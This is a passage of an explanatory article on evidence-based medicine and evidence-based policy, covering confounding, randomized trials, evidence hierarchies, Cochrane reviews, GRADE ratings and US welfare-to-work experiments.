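# Evidence-Based Medicine, Evidence-Based Policy and Their Critics

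## Kinds of evidence and the reason for randomizing

In evidence-based medicine, doctors choose treatments based on published research, giving some kinds more weight than others. The approach ranks randomized trials, where chance decides who receives a treatment, near the top, and expert opinion and reasoning from how the body works near the bottom. Evidence-based policy applies much the same ranking to government decisions, such as whether to shrink school classes or pay for a job-training scheme.

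Trials are slow and expensive, though, and some can never be run. No ethics committee would let researchers assign teenagers to thirty years of smoking, and a country cannot both join a currency union and stay out of it. Most of the argument about the ranking is therefore about when a decision should wait for a trial and what should count as evidence when no trial is possible. Any answer has to start from what a trial does that other studies do not.

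### A useless drug that seems to save lives

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients with the same infection, 1,000 with mild cases and 1,000 with severe ones. 5% of the mild cases die, and 25% of the severe cases. A new drug becomes available, but it has no effect. Doctors are wary of trying it on the weakest patients, so they give it to 800 mild cases and 200 severe ones. The other 200 mild and 800 severe cases don't get it.

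| Group | Mild cases (deaths) | Severe cases (deaths) | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, doctors choose | 800 (40) | 200 (50) | 9% |
| Untreated, doctors choose | 200 (10) | 800 (200) | 21% |
| Either group, chance chooses | about 500 (25) | about 500 (125) | about 15% |

The two groups already differed in severity, which influences both who gets the drug and who dies. Comparing their mortality rates of 9% and 21% therefore leads to the wrong conclusion that the drug more than halves mortality. Epidemiologists call this confounding, a false or distorted association that arises because the compared groups differed from the start, and severity is the confounder here. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, gives an everyday example. People who carry cigarette lighters may show a higher risk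 of stroke, but only because smokers carry lighters.

The hospital is invented, but the pattern is common. According to *Sensible Introduction of MR-Guided Radiotherapy* (2021), an article on radiotherapy guided by magnetic resonance imaging, patients who get an innovative treatment tend to be fitter, better educated and better informed than those who do not. The bias can also run the other way. If the two groups in the table were swapped, the same inert drug would appear to more than double mortality. In intensive care, doctors often treat the sickest patients differently, and *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* (Sjoding, Luo and colleagues, 2015) used simulations to study how this can make a treatment look useless or harmful when it is neither.

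One remedy, which statisticians call adjustment, is to compare like with like. Among the mild cases 5% die with or without the drug, and among the severe cases 25% do, so the drug's apparent effect disappears. Adjustment works here only if somebody recorded severity well. General fitness or a healthy way of life is much harder to measure, and researchers cannot adjust for a difference that nobody noticed.

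Random assignment tends to balance both measured and unmeasured differences between groups. If chance decides who gets the drug, about half of the severe cases end up in each group, as do about half of the smokers and half of the people with a protective gene that no one has discovered. Both groups then come out near 15%.

Randomizing makes large groups nearly alike, but seldom exactly alike. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance typically produces a gap in mortality of a point or two (the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points) and would practically never produce one of 12 points. With 20 patients in each group, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and a gap of 12 would be unremarkable. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on how researchers should report randomized trials, advise that plain randomizing can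 usually be trusted to make groups roughly comparable once a trial has several hundred participants. Chance imbalances remain possible at any size, but randomizing lets researchers calculate how large they are likely to be. Nobody can do that for imbalances caused by the preferences of the doctors in the example.

### What a randomized trial involves

A randomized trial assigns people or groups by chance to a treatment or a comparison condition, so that only the treatment differs systematically between the two conditions. The comparison may be the standard treatment, no treatment, or a placebo, which is a fake treatment made to look like the real one.

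In random assignment, each participant has a known probability of receiving each treatment, and nobody can predict which it will be. Giving the drug to every second patient or assigning it by date of birth is not random, because the next assignment is predictable. A doctor who can see that the next patient is due for the drug may hold back a frail one, and severity then confounds the comparison again. Trial staff therefore use a central computer or sealed opaque envelopes to hide each assignment until the patient has enrolled, a precaution called allocation concealment. Hopewell and colleagues report that trials with inadequate or unclear concealment have yielded larger estimates of benefit than well-concealed ones.

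Blinding protects the trial after assignment by keeping the people involved from knowing who received which treatment. Patients who know they are on the new drug may report feeling better, their doctors may give them extra care, and an assessor may interpret an ambiguous scan in the drug's favor. The label "double blind" is imprecise. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 200 trials with that label, in which the investigators had blinded 18 different combinations of people. Blinding matters most where the outcome involves judgment, as with pain, and is unlikely to matter for counting deaths from any cause. It is sometimes impossible, because a patient can tell, for example, whether a nurse is drawing blood from the ear or the thumb.

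The analysis can still undo the balance that randomizing created between the groups. Patients who stop a treatment are often doing badly on it, so a researcher who excludes them is left with the healthier ones. *Study design* (2016) therefore recommends that the main analysis should usually compare the groups as first assigned, whatever the patients went on to do. Trialists call this intention-to-treat analysis. Researchers generally report the result with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data. If they ran 100 similar trials, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true effect.

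Why does all this justify talk of causes? Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (RCT is short for randomized controlled trial), sets out the logic in three premises:

1. If an outcome is more probable in one group than in another, some cause explains the difference.
2. Everything that affects the outcome, apart from the treatment and its consequences, has the same distribution in both groups.
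3. The outcome is more probable in the treated group.

It follows that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some members of that group. As Cartwright makes clear, other methods can reach equally firm conclusions if their own assumptions hold. In a trial, much of the support for the assumptions comes from the design, because random assignment and blinding support the second premise and a large sample supports the third. Most other studies have to rely on outside knowledge for that support.

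### The other kinds of evidence

In an observational study, researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, but do not assign the treatment themselves. They use the same methods to study harmful exposures such as smoke or dust. In a cohort study, researchers follow exposed and unexposed people forward in time and count who falls ill. In a case-control study, they start with people who already have the disease and similar people who do not, then look back for differences in exposure. A case-control study is much quicker for a rare disease, since a cohort might need many thousands of members before a handful fell ill.

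A case report describes a single patient, and a case series describes several. Neither has a comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the treatment. They can still give the first sign of an unexpected side effect.

A systematic review uses stated rules to find all the studies on a question, so that reviewers cannot simply pick the ones they like. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results into one estimate. The two terms are often confused, but the distinction matters because pooling results does not correct flaws in the studies. If ten hospitals all gave the useless drug to their milder cases, a meta-analysis of their results would wrongly show a benefit, with a narrow margin of error.

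Mechanistic evidence concerns the parts and processes by which a cause would produce its effect. The case against smoking included both observational and mechanistic evidence. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) cited observational evidence that death rates from lung cancer were nine to ten times higher in cigarette smokers than in non-smokers. Hill also pointed to changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and to substances in cigarette smoke that cause skin cancer in laboratory animals. These findings are mechanistic because they bear on how smoke could cause the disease, regardless of the death rates. Expert judgment is a specialist's conclusion from training and experience, often given without an explicit account of the studies behind it.

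A study of any design may measure a surrogate outcome, which is easier to measure than the outcome that matters and stands in for it. Doctors care whether a heart patient survives, but deaths may take years to accumulate, while an irregular heart rhythm shows up on a monitor the same day. Heart rhythm is a reliable substitute only if treatments that improve it also keep people alive. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) scale places evidence limited to intermediate or physiological outcomes in its lowest level, along with opinion and usual practice.

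### The evidence pyramid

Textbooks and library guides usually draw the ranking, or evidence hierarchy, as a pyramid. From the top down it runs roughly as follows.

| Level | Type of evidence | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses, ideally of randomized trials | They gather all the studies by stated rules, and pooling reduces the play of chance |
| 2 | Individual randomized trials | Chance forms the groups |
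| 3 | Cohort studies | There is a comparison group, but confounding is possible |
| 4 | Case-control studies | As for cohorts, and researchers must also reconstruct past exposure |
| 5 | Case series and case reports | There is no comparison group |
| 6 | Animal and laboratory research, mechanistic reasoning, expert opinion | None of these compares outcomes in patients |

Versions of the evidence pyramid differ, mostly at the base. The UC Davis Library puts animal and laboratory studies there, while the University of British Columbia Library puts expert opinion. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence (March 2009)* combines the two in its fifth and last level, which covers expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or opinion based on physiology, bench research or "first principles".

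The Oxford table is also finer-grained than the pyramid. A poor randomized trial, for instance one that kept track of fewer than 80% of its participants, drops to the level of a single cohort study. And the order depends on the question. For the effect of a treatment, the best evidence is a systematic review of randomized trials. For prognosis, meaning how a disease usually develops, it is a systematic review of cohorts that researchers have followed from an early stage of the illness, since there is no treatment to assign. (GRADE, a system widely used in health guidelines, rates a whole body of evidence and treats study design as only one consideration.)

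Murad, Asi and colleagues (2016) point out in *New evidence pyramid* that most versions of the pyramid rank evidence by internal validity, the degree to which a study correctly identifies what caused the outcome among the people studied. External validity is the degree to which its result holds for other people, places, times or scales. A study can have much of one and little of the other. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, describe the usual trade-off: randomized trials may be internally valid but often enroll unrepresentative people, while observational data may reflect the population better but remain open to unmeasured confounding.

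Random assignment, which divides the people already in a study into comparable groups, is easily confused with random sampling, which picks people for a study from a larger population so that they resemble it. Most trials use random assignment but not random sampling, because they take patients who meet the entry rules and agree to join.

The result of a flawless trial may not hold in a clinic with a different mix of patients. A second invented drug cuts mortality among severe cases from 25% to 15% but does nothing for mild cases, whose mortality stays at 5%. In a flawless trial with equal numbers of each, mortality falls from 15% to 10%. In a clinic where nine patients in ten are mild cases, the drug lowers mortality from 7% to 6%, a gain of one percentage point instead of the five that the clinic expected from the trial.

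### Three questions that often run together

"Does it work?" can mean at least three things.

The first question is whether the treatment worked among the people in the study. This is the question of internal validity, the one randomized trials are best suited to answer.

Cartwright distinguishes the claim "it works somewhere" from the claim "it will work for us", and argues that a trial by itself supports only the first. Researchers draw a related distinction between efficacy, whether a treatment does more good than harm under the best conditions, and effectiveness, whether it does so under ordinary ones. A drug that works when trial nurses check every dose may fail when patients forget half their pills. Predicting whether a treatment will work in a new setting requires knowing how that setting differs from the trial's and which differences affect how well the treatment works.

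No ranking of study designs can settle whether the evidence is enough to act on, because the answer depends on what is at stake as well as on what is likely. Hill, a British medical statistician, argued that the strength of evidence needed depends on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, since in Hill's view little harm would follow if the suspicion proved false. Fair evidence might be enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workshop. But Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up cigarettes and the fats and sugar they enjoy. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, think Hill underrated the harm in the first example, but they consider the principle perhaps the most important in the lecture: a policy is worth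 adopting if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, whether or not anyone has proved the link.

For example, suppose a restriction imposes a burden of 1 unit whether or not the hazard is real, and prevents 20 units of harm if it is. On average, the benefit outweighs the burden if the probability of a real hazard is above 1 in 20. If the burden is 10 units, the probability has to be above 1 in 2. The same study could justify the restriction at the lower burden and fall well short of justifying it at the higher one.

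This calculation should include waiting too, because keeping things as they are is also a decision, as Phillips and Goodman note. Waiting for a trial makes sense if the result could change the choice and the delay will do little harm. If the trial would take twenty years, or cannot happen at all, someone has to choose using the evidence already available. The 2009 Oxford table opens with a doctor who must advise a patient but has only flawed studies to rely on. It recommends giving the advice and telling the patient about the flaws.

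## How McMaster and Cochrane built a ranking of evidence

Doctors ran randomized trials for about thirty years before anyone published a formal ranking with trials at the top. The best-known early trial tested streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis of the lungs. Britain's Medical Research Council had too little of the drug for everyone, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. Hill, who later weighed the evidence on smoking, used random numbers to assign patients to treatments, and the staff kept the assignments in sealed envelopes. The Council reported in 1948 that 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin and bed rest had died within six months, against 14 of the 52 given bed rest alone.

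In the United States, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 did much to make trials routine. Since 1938 manufacturers had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The amendments added a requirement of "substantial evidence" that it worked, which Congress defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The political push came from thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with that disaster, which was a failure of safety involving a drug the FDA had never approved. Under the new rule, the FDA also reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective.

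The law did not mention randomization, and FDA regulations still allow comparison with past patients in special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality. Archie Cochrane, a Scottish epidemiologist, argued in *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972) that a health service with a limited budget should spend it on treatments that work, and that randomized trials were the most reliable way to find out which those were. In 1979 he criticized the medical profession for never having organized a critical summary of all the relevant trials, arranged by specialty and regularly updated.

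The first influential ranking also came out in 1979. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination sorted the evidence for each test or measure into levels to decide which ones belonged in a routine check-up.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| I | At least one properly randomized trial |
| II-1 | Well-designed cohort or case-control studies, preferably from more than one center |
| II-2 | Comparisons between times or places with and without the measure, or dramatic results without a control group, such as those of penicillin in the 1940s |
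| III | Opinions of respected authorities, descriptive studies, reports of expert committees |

This ranking has no distinct level for laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms. The task force graded its recommendations separately, from A to E.

### Critical appraisal at McMaster

The people who turned such lists into a way of practicing medicine worked at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. According to *Evidence-Based Medicine*, a short history of the movement (Zimerman, 2013), McMaster's new medical school taught through patients' problems and had the world's first department of clinical epidemiology. Clinical epidemiology is the use of statistical methods in the care of individual patients. David Sackett directed the department. Alvan Feinstein, a Yale physician who had first studied mathematics, had proposed creating it and spent two years there as a visiting professor.

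In 1978 Sackett gathered the department's methods into a short course called "Critical Appraisal", in which small groups took a clinical problem and learned to judge whether the relevant studies could be trusted. A series of nine articles in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* followed in 1981. Doctors had reason to want such help. Davidoff, Haynes and colleagues (1995), in *Evidence based medicine*, calculated that keeping up with adult internal medicine alone in 1992 would have meant reading about 17 articles a day.

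In about 1990 Gordon Guyatt, a younger member of the department, built a training program for hospital doctors around critical appraisal. He has recalled first proposing to call it "scientific medicine", which angered colleagues because it implied that theirs was unscientific. The phrase "evidence-based medicine" appeared in a short editorial in 1991 and then, on November 4, 1992, in the title of an article in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Guyatt and Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor at JAMA, had planned the launch to have as much effect as possible, and a "working group" signed the article to give it the authority of a consensus. By 1997 more than 1,000 articles had used the phrase, though, as Zimerman points out, the methods were by then decades old.

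### What the 1992 manifesto demoted

*Evidence-Based Medicine* (Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues, 1992) opens with a 43-year-old man who has just had a first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In "the way of the past", a senior doctor tells the trainee that the risk is high, without giving a number, and the trainee passes this on to the patient. In "the way of the future", the trainee spends half an hour and $2.68 on a literature search and finds one relevant study. She can tell the patient that his risk of another seizure is between 43% and 51% within a year, and probably below 20% once he has gone 18 months without one. Because the question is about prognosis, the founding example of evidence-based medicine doesn't involve a randomized trial.

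The authors then set out what they took doctors to have assumed until then, and what should replace it.

| Former assumption | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Unsystematic clinical experience is a valid source of knowledge about prognosis, tests and treatments | Experience is crucial, especially where nobody will ever run a test, but systematic records deserve more confidence |
| Understanding how a disease works is a sufficient guide to practice | It is necessary but insufficient, because predictions from it may be wrong |
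| Medical training and common sense are enough to evaluate new tests and treatments | Doctors must also learn rules for judging evidence |
| Expertise and experience are enough to write valid guidelines | Authority counts for much less, and doctors can learn to check experts' claims themselves |

The second row has caused the most argument. "Pathophysiologic rationale" means reasoning from how a disease disturbs the body to what ought to help, and the manifesto held that it was not a *sufficient* ground for decisions. There was good reason for this, since a randomized trial had recently shown that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats killed patients. But the manifesto also kept two uses for mechanisms that trials could not replace. Most patients would not have qualified for the relevant trial, because they are too old or too sick, or have another illness as well, and a doctor who understands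 the disease can better judge whether the result applies to them. And where good studies are scarce, doctors have to rely on their understanding of the disease. Later defenders of mechanistic evidence have asked for more than this, but the manifesto already gave mechanisms a larger role than the pyramid does by putting them in its bottom layer.

It is just as moderate about unrandomized studies. It warns teachers against "nihilism", meaning the treatment of any study without randomization as useless, and advises them to point out cases where a study breaks a rule without weakening the conclusion. It also says doctors should be open about the basis of each decision. In one of its model explanations, a patient who has had a heart attack has a 4% risk of a major vascular event in the next year. Trials suggest that aspirin cuts this risk by a quarter, to 3%, so doctors must treat 100 such patients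 to prevent one event. In another, a doctor prescribes ten days of antibiotics for pneumonia and admits that the number is arbitrary because nobody has studied it systematically.

The checklist for students was cruder than the argument around it. For a study of treatment, it had two questions: whether the researchers had assigned patients at random, and whether they had accounted for all of them at the end. It was short so as not to overwhelm beginners, but a reader could easily come away with the question about randomization and little else.

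The new approach had little support by this standard. The authors conceded that no one was likely to run a long-term randomized trial comparing evidence-based with traditional medical education. They had short studies showing that students could learn the skills, and a comparison in which McMaster graduates knew more about current guidelines on high blood pressure than graduates of a traditional school. That comparison could be confounded, since students who choose an unusual school may differ from the rest. The authors therefore relied on the argument that doctors who can tell strong evidence from weak will probably treat patients better, while admitting that "compelling rationale has often proved misleading". They recommended the approach to doctors who found the argument convincing, and to skeptics who thought it unlikely to do harm and more fun to practice.

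### Cochrane reviews

A doctor who searches the literature for each patient rarely has time to find every study, let alone combine them. In the 1970s Iain Chalmers, a British obstetrician, responded to Cochrane's complaint about missing summaries by starting to collect controlled trials of care around birth. Colleagues helped search the journals and wrote to obstetricians to ask about unpublished trials. This work produced an electronic database of perinatal trials and, in 1989, *Effective Care in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, which Chalmers edited with Marc Keirse and Murray Enkin. Enkin worked at McMaster and belonged to the group behind the 1992 manifesto. Chalmers opened the Cochrane Centre in Oxford in 1992, and an international network, the Cochrane Collaboration, followed in 1993 to do the same for all of health care.

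The Cochrane Collaboration's logo, a simplified plot of seven trials, shows why pooling mattered. In these trials, doctors gave corticosteroids, a class of hormone drugs, to women about to give birth too early, to help the babies' lungs mature. Liggins and Howie published the first in 1972, with 282 women in New Zealand. In the treated group, 3.2% of the babies died soon after birth, compared with 15.0% in the control group. Each horizontal line in the logo is one trial's confidence interval, and the vertical line marks no effect. Only two of the seven intervals lie clear of the vertical line, so a doctor reading the trials one at a time would have found most of them inconclusive. The diamond underneath shows the pooled result, which is clear of the line.

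By 1991 seven more trials had strengthened the evidence, and reviewers put the reduction in the odds of death at 30% to 50%. But nobody had published a systematic review until 1989, and most obstetricians had not realized how well the treatment worked. According to Cochrane, tens of thousands of premature babies probably suffered or died unnecessarily. Later evidence has confirmed the benefit, but the estimated effect is smaller. In a 2020 Cochrane review of 27 trials and more than 11,000 women, corticosteroids reduced deaths among newborns by 22% (95% confidence interval 13% to 30%).

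A Cochrane review follows fixed steps:

1. The authors publish a protocol that states the question, the kinds of study they will include and the analyses they plan. This keeps the results from influencing the rules.
2. They search several databases and trial registers, and look for unpublished work.
3. At least two people independently decide which studies qualify and extract the data, then settle any disagreements.
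4. They assess each study's risk of bias, including how it assigned patients and what happened to those who dropped out.
5. They pool the results if the studies are similar enough, rate the certainty of the evidence, and update the review as new trials appear.

Searching for unpublished trials can change a review's conclusion. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Researchers left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and published 11 as positive. Journal readers would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, although the FDA had judged only about half of the 74 positive.

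### Cookbooks and clinical judgment

Many doctors disliked the new movement. They complained that it reduced medicine to following recipes, or "cookbook medicine", that it devalued judgment built up over years of practice, and that managers would use it to cut costs. Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues had used the same phrase in 1992 for something they opposed, listing the appeal of cookbook medicine among the obstacles to teaching critical appraisal.

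Sackett and four colleagues replied in the *British Medical Journal* in 1996. In a passage Zimerman quotes, they defined evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. They argued that a doctor needs both outside evidence and the clinical expertise to decide whether it applies to a particular patient. They denied that the approach was restricted to trials. Questions about a diagnostic test or a prognosis call for other designs, some treatments for otherwise fatal conditions need no trial, and when no trial exists the doctor should look for the next best evidence. They expected that doctors who gave every patient the most effective treatment might well raise costs.

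The reply answered the charge of recipe-following better than it answered a more technical objection from Feinstein, the former visitor to McMaster. In 1997, he and Ralph Horwitz argued that a trial gives a result for an average randomized patient, while doctors need to know about patients with a particular severity of disease, mix of symptoms and other illnesses. Sackett and colleagues had left that problem to clinical expertise without explaining how an expert should solve it.

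The cookbook objection became more apt as the movement changed. The plan in 1992 was for each doctor to appraise the original studies. By 2000, according to *The forgotten capitulation of evidence-based medicine*, a historical article, Guyatt had concluded that this was too ambitious and that most doctors would use evidence that others had appraised. From then on, the movement relied mainly on guidelines, and therefore on the people who rated the evidence for them.

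### How GRADE rates evidence

By then, guideline writers were using many rival rating systems, most of which did not separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A working group formed in 2000 to replace them with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure, and the GRADE Book has been replacing it since 2024.

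A panel first specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes that matter to patients. It then rates the evidence separately for each outcome, because a flaw such as a lack of blinding matters more for some outcomes than for others. Each rating is "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". "High" means that the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

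Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from observational studies starts with a rating of low. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating, each by one or two levels. The examples in the table come from Schünemann and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Guyatt, Wang and colleagues.

| Reason to rate down | What the raters look for | Example |
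|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Three trials of back surgery with poor concealment and potentially biased surgeons rating the results: down two levels |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ for no known reason | Two studies suggest benefit and two suggest harm |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question | Trials in seasonal flu, applied to avian flu: down two levels |
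| Imprecision | Too few patients or events to rule out a different conclusion | One trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease with 11 patients: down two levels |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavorable studies are missing | Eleven small trials of a hemorrhoid treatment, all with industry funding: grounds for suspicion |

Raters can also move observational evidence up for three reasons. One is a large effect, which they measure by the relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues advise considering one level up if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because confounding is unlikely to produce differences of that size. For example, babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs, which justifies one level. The nine-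 to tenfold difference in lung cancer deaths that Hill cited would justify two, which would raise the evidence to "high" even without trials.

The rule applies only to studies without serious flaws. In the invented hospital, mortality was 9% with the useless drug and 21% without it, a relative risk of 0.43, which passes the first threshold. Careful raters would notice that nobody had adjusted for severity and would rate the evidence very low. If they missed this, the rule would raise a false result to moderate certainty.

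Another reason to rate up is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment or exposure goes with more of the effect. A gradient can also mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee drinking, but heavy smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause. The third reason is that any plausible confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it, as when doctors give a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still do better.

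GRADE gives no starting level to mechanisms or to expert opinion, which Schünemann and colleagues regard as an interpretation of evidence rather than a kind of evidence. Mechanisms are considered mainly under indirectness. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes two antibody treatments for covid-19 that had reduced deaths in trials. When the virus changed, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer neutralized it well. A World Health Organization (WHO) panel concluded that the old trials now provided little evidence about current patients, and it strongly recommended against the drugs without waiting for new trials. *Core GRADE 5* calls mechanistic reasoning "less secure" than direct evidence, but in this case it was enough for the panel to set aside randomized trials.

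Both of these 2025 papers belong to Core GRADE, a seven-paper series in the *British Medical Journal* that reduces the system to its essentials. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) explains that twenty years of separate papers had left the guidance disorganized and partly out of date. Core GRADE keeps large effects and dose-response as reasons to rate evidence up, but drops the reason concerning hidden effects.

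### Certainty and recommendations

GRADE's designers regard it as GRADE's defining feature that it rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A strong recommendation means that nearly all patients should get the treatment (or avoid it), while a weak or "conditional" recommendation means that the right choice depends on the patient. High-certainty evidence can lead to a weak recommendation. In one kind of advanced lung cancer, for example, trials show with high certainty that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months, but the combination is harder on patients, and people differ on whether the extra time is worth it.

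The separation is not complete, because in a guideline the rating for imprecision depends on how large a benefit would justify the treatment. Schünemann and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a benefit of 0.5% would be worth having, and the evidence is precise enough because the whole interval lies above that. If the drug is toxic and only a benefit of at least 1% would justify it, the same interval is too wide because it extends below 1%, and certainty drops a level.

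Low-certainty evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation, but *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) allows five exceptions. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment that might save a dying patient, such as vitamin K for someone on a blood thinner who is bleeding into the brain. It may strongly recommend against a treatment or test whose benefit is doubtful but whose harm or cost is well established, such as whole-body scans for cancer in healthy people. It may also strongly recommend against a treatment with modest benefits that might cause catastrophic harm. The other two exceptions concern choices between similar treatments where one appears safer. The WHO adopted GRADE in 2007, but *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* found that such recommendations were frequent in WHO guidelines and often did not fit GRADE's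 guidance.

In 2025 the difference between the certainty of evidence and a recommendation became a political issue. Guyatt had taken part in systematic reviews of puberty blockers, hormone therapy and chest surgery for transgender children and young adults. The Advocate reports that the reviews found evidence of low or very low certainty. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group skeptical of such treatment for minors, had provided funding, and opponents of the treatment were using ratings like these to argue for legal bans. Guyatt has said of such ratings, "Low-quality evidence doesn't mean it doesn't work. It means we don't know." On August 14, he and four McMaster colleagues published a statement of protest. They wrote that it is "unconscionable to forbid clinicians from delivering gender-affirming care", a passage that Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?*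 quotes critically, and that respect for patients' autonomy becomes particularly important when certainty is low.

SEGM objected that this would entitle patients to any treatment whatever its risks, an objection Guyatt called "nonsense" in Mother Jones. Genspect, a campaign group opposed to the statement, argues in *Unconscionable Cowardice* that the appeal to autonomy fails because adolescents cannot properly weigh a permanent loss of fertility. That argument is about consent and values, so a certainty rating cannot settle it. Human Rights Watch's *We're Having the Wrong Fight Over Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (2026) objects that the bans turn uncertainty into a reason for prohibition. It also maintains that randomized trials would be unethical because they would withhold care with "established benefits", but the reviews did not find that the benefits were established.

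Under GRADE's rules, a low rating alone doesn't support a ban. A ban is stricter than a strong recommendation against a treatment, which still lets a doctor make exceptions. Andrews and colleagues allow even that recommendation on low-rated evidence only when there is a further argument about harm. Nor does a low rating show that a treatment should be available. In 1979 the Canadian Task Force gave a C where the evidence was poor, in which case a recommendation might rest on other grounds, and reserved D and E for measures that fair or good evidence counted against.

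## How the medical model reached public policy

People began to speak of "evidence-based policy" in the late 1990s, a few years after the McMaster group launched "evidence-based medicine". Governments took part of the idea from doctors, but randomized trials of social programs cannot have come from the medical movement, because American researchers were already running large ones by the late 1960s, more than twenty years before the movement's 1992 manifesto.

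### Baron's history and an older one

In *A Brief History of Evidence-Based Policy*, Baron (2018) defines evidence-based policy as running rigorous studies, especially randomized trials, and then spending money on whatever they show to work. In Baron's account, both practices appeared first in medicine, soon after the Second World War. The streptomycin trial and the 1954 trials of the Salk polio vaccine showed that randomized trials could establish whether a treatment or vaccine worked, and the 1962 drug law gave companies a commercial reason to run them. Between 1966 and 1995, the number of clinical research articles based on randomized trials rose from about 100 to about 10,000 a year. Baron writes that social policy followed much more slowly.

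Baron shows that medicine succeeded first, but not that social researchers learned from it. The earliest social trial on Baron's list, the Cambridge-Somerville study of boys at risk of delinquency, began in the 1930s, before the streptomycin trial.

The large social experiments came a generation later, and economic questions prompted several of them. One question was about the negative income tax, under which the government guarantees everyone a minimum payment and withdraws it gradually as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $10,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone earning $8,000 would receive $6,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $20,000. The obvious worry was that people would work less. Four large trials begun in the late 1960s and the 1970s found modest falls in employment and earnings. The Nixon administration had proposed a version of the policy, and the House of Representatives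 had passed it, but Baron thinks the trial results probably reduced interest in the idea.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in 1971, dealt with health but again addressed an economic question. Researchers randomly assigned families to plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. An observational comparison would have been hard to trust, because people who expect to be ill tend to choose generous insurance. Families whose care was free used more of it but were no healthier on average, although poor people with high blood pressure did benefit.

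The influence of these early trials had little to do with their quality. Perry and Abecedarian, two small studies of preschool education, departed from strict random assignment, but the large effects they reported inspired federal, state and local programs. Few people in government ever heard of the Cambridge-Somerville study, which found that its program had done harm.

### The welfare-to-work trials

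Random assignment became a routine part of American welfare policy in the 1980s, largely through MDRC, a research organization that the Ford Foundation had created to run a trial of subsidized jobs. The jobs helped mothers on welfare, but the results for ex-offenders, former addicts and young people were disappointing. Like other large social experiments of the time, the trial tested a program that outsiders had designed for the study. In the early 1980s MDRC began eight trials in which states instead tested their own welfare-to-work programs through their ordinary welfare offices.

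The federal government then gave states a reason to run trials. Under Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton, a state that wanted an exemption from federal welfare rules had to agree to evaluate its reform rigorously, with a randomized trial wherever feasible. As in drug licensing, permission was tied to a trial, but a state could start its reform as soon as it promised one, while a drug company needs its trial results before it can sell the drug. A 1988 law had also required trials of some welfare reforms. Baron counts more than 85 trials that the federal health department paid for or made possible in the 1980s and 1990s.

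Many of the trials addressed a practical disagreement about how to move people from welfare into work. Some programs pushed people to find a job quickly, with short training courses and help in searching, while others began with remedial education. The job-first programs raised employment and earnings more and cost much less. Three of the best, two in California and one in Oregon, raised employment and earnings by 20% to 50% over several years and saved the government between $2,500 and $7,500 per person in 2017 dollars. Minnesota combined compulsory services with extra payments to people who found work. Among single parents who had long been on welfare, 75% ended up below the poverty line, compared with 85% without the program.

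Officials and others involved say the findings helped build agreement on the strict work requirements in the 1996 federal welfare law. That is plausible, but it rests on their recollections. Most of the reports that Baron cites for the figures above came out after 1996, so Congress can have known only part of this evidence. The law also went beyond what these trials had tested by setting a five-year limit on federally funded benefits for most families and replacing an open-ended entitlement with fixed grants to the states.

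### What medicine supplied

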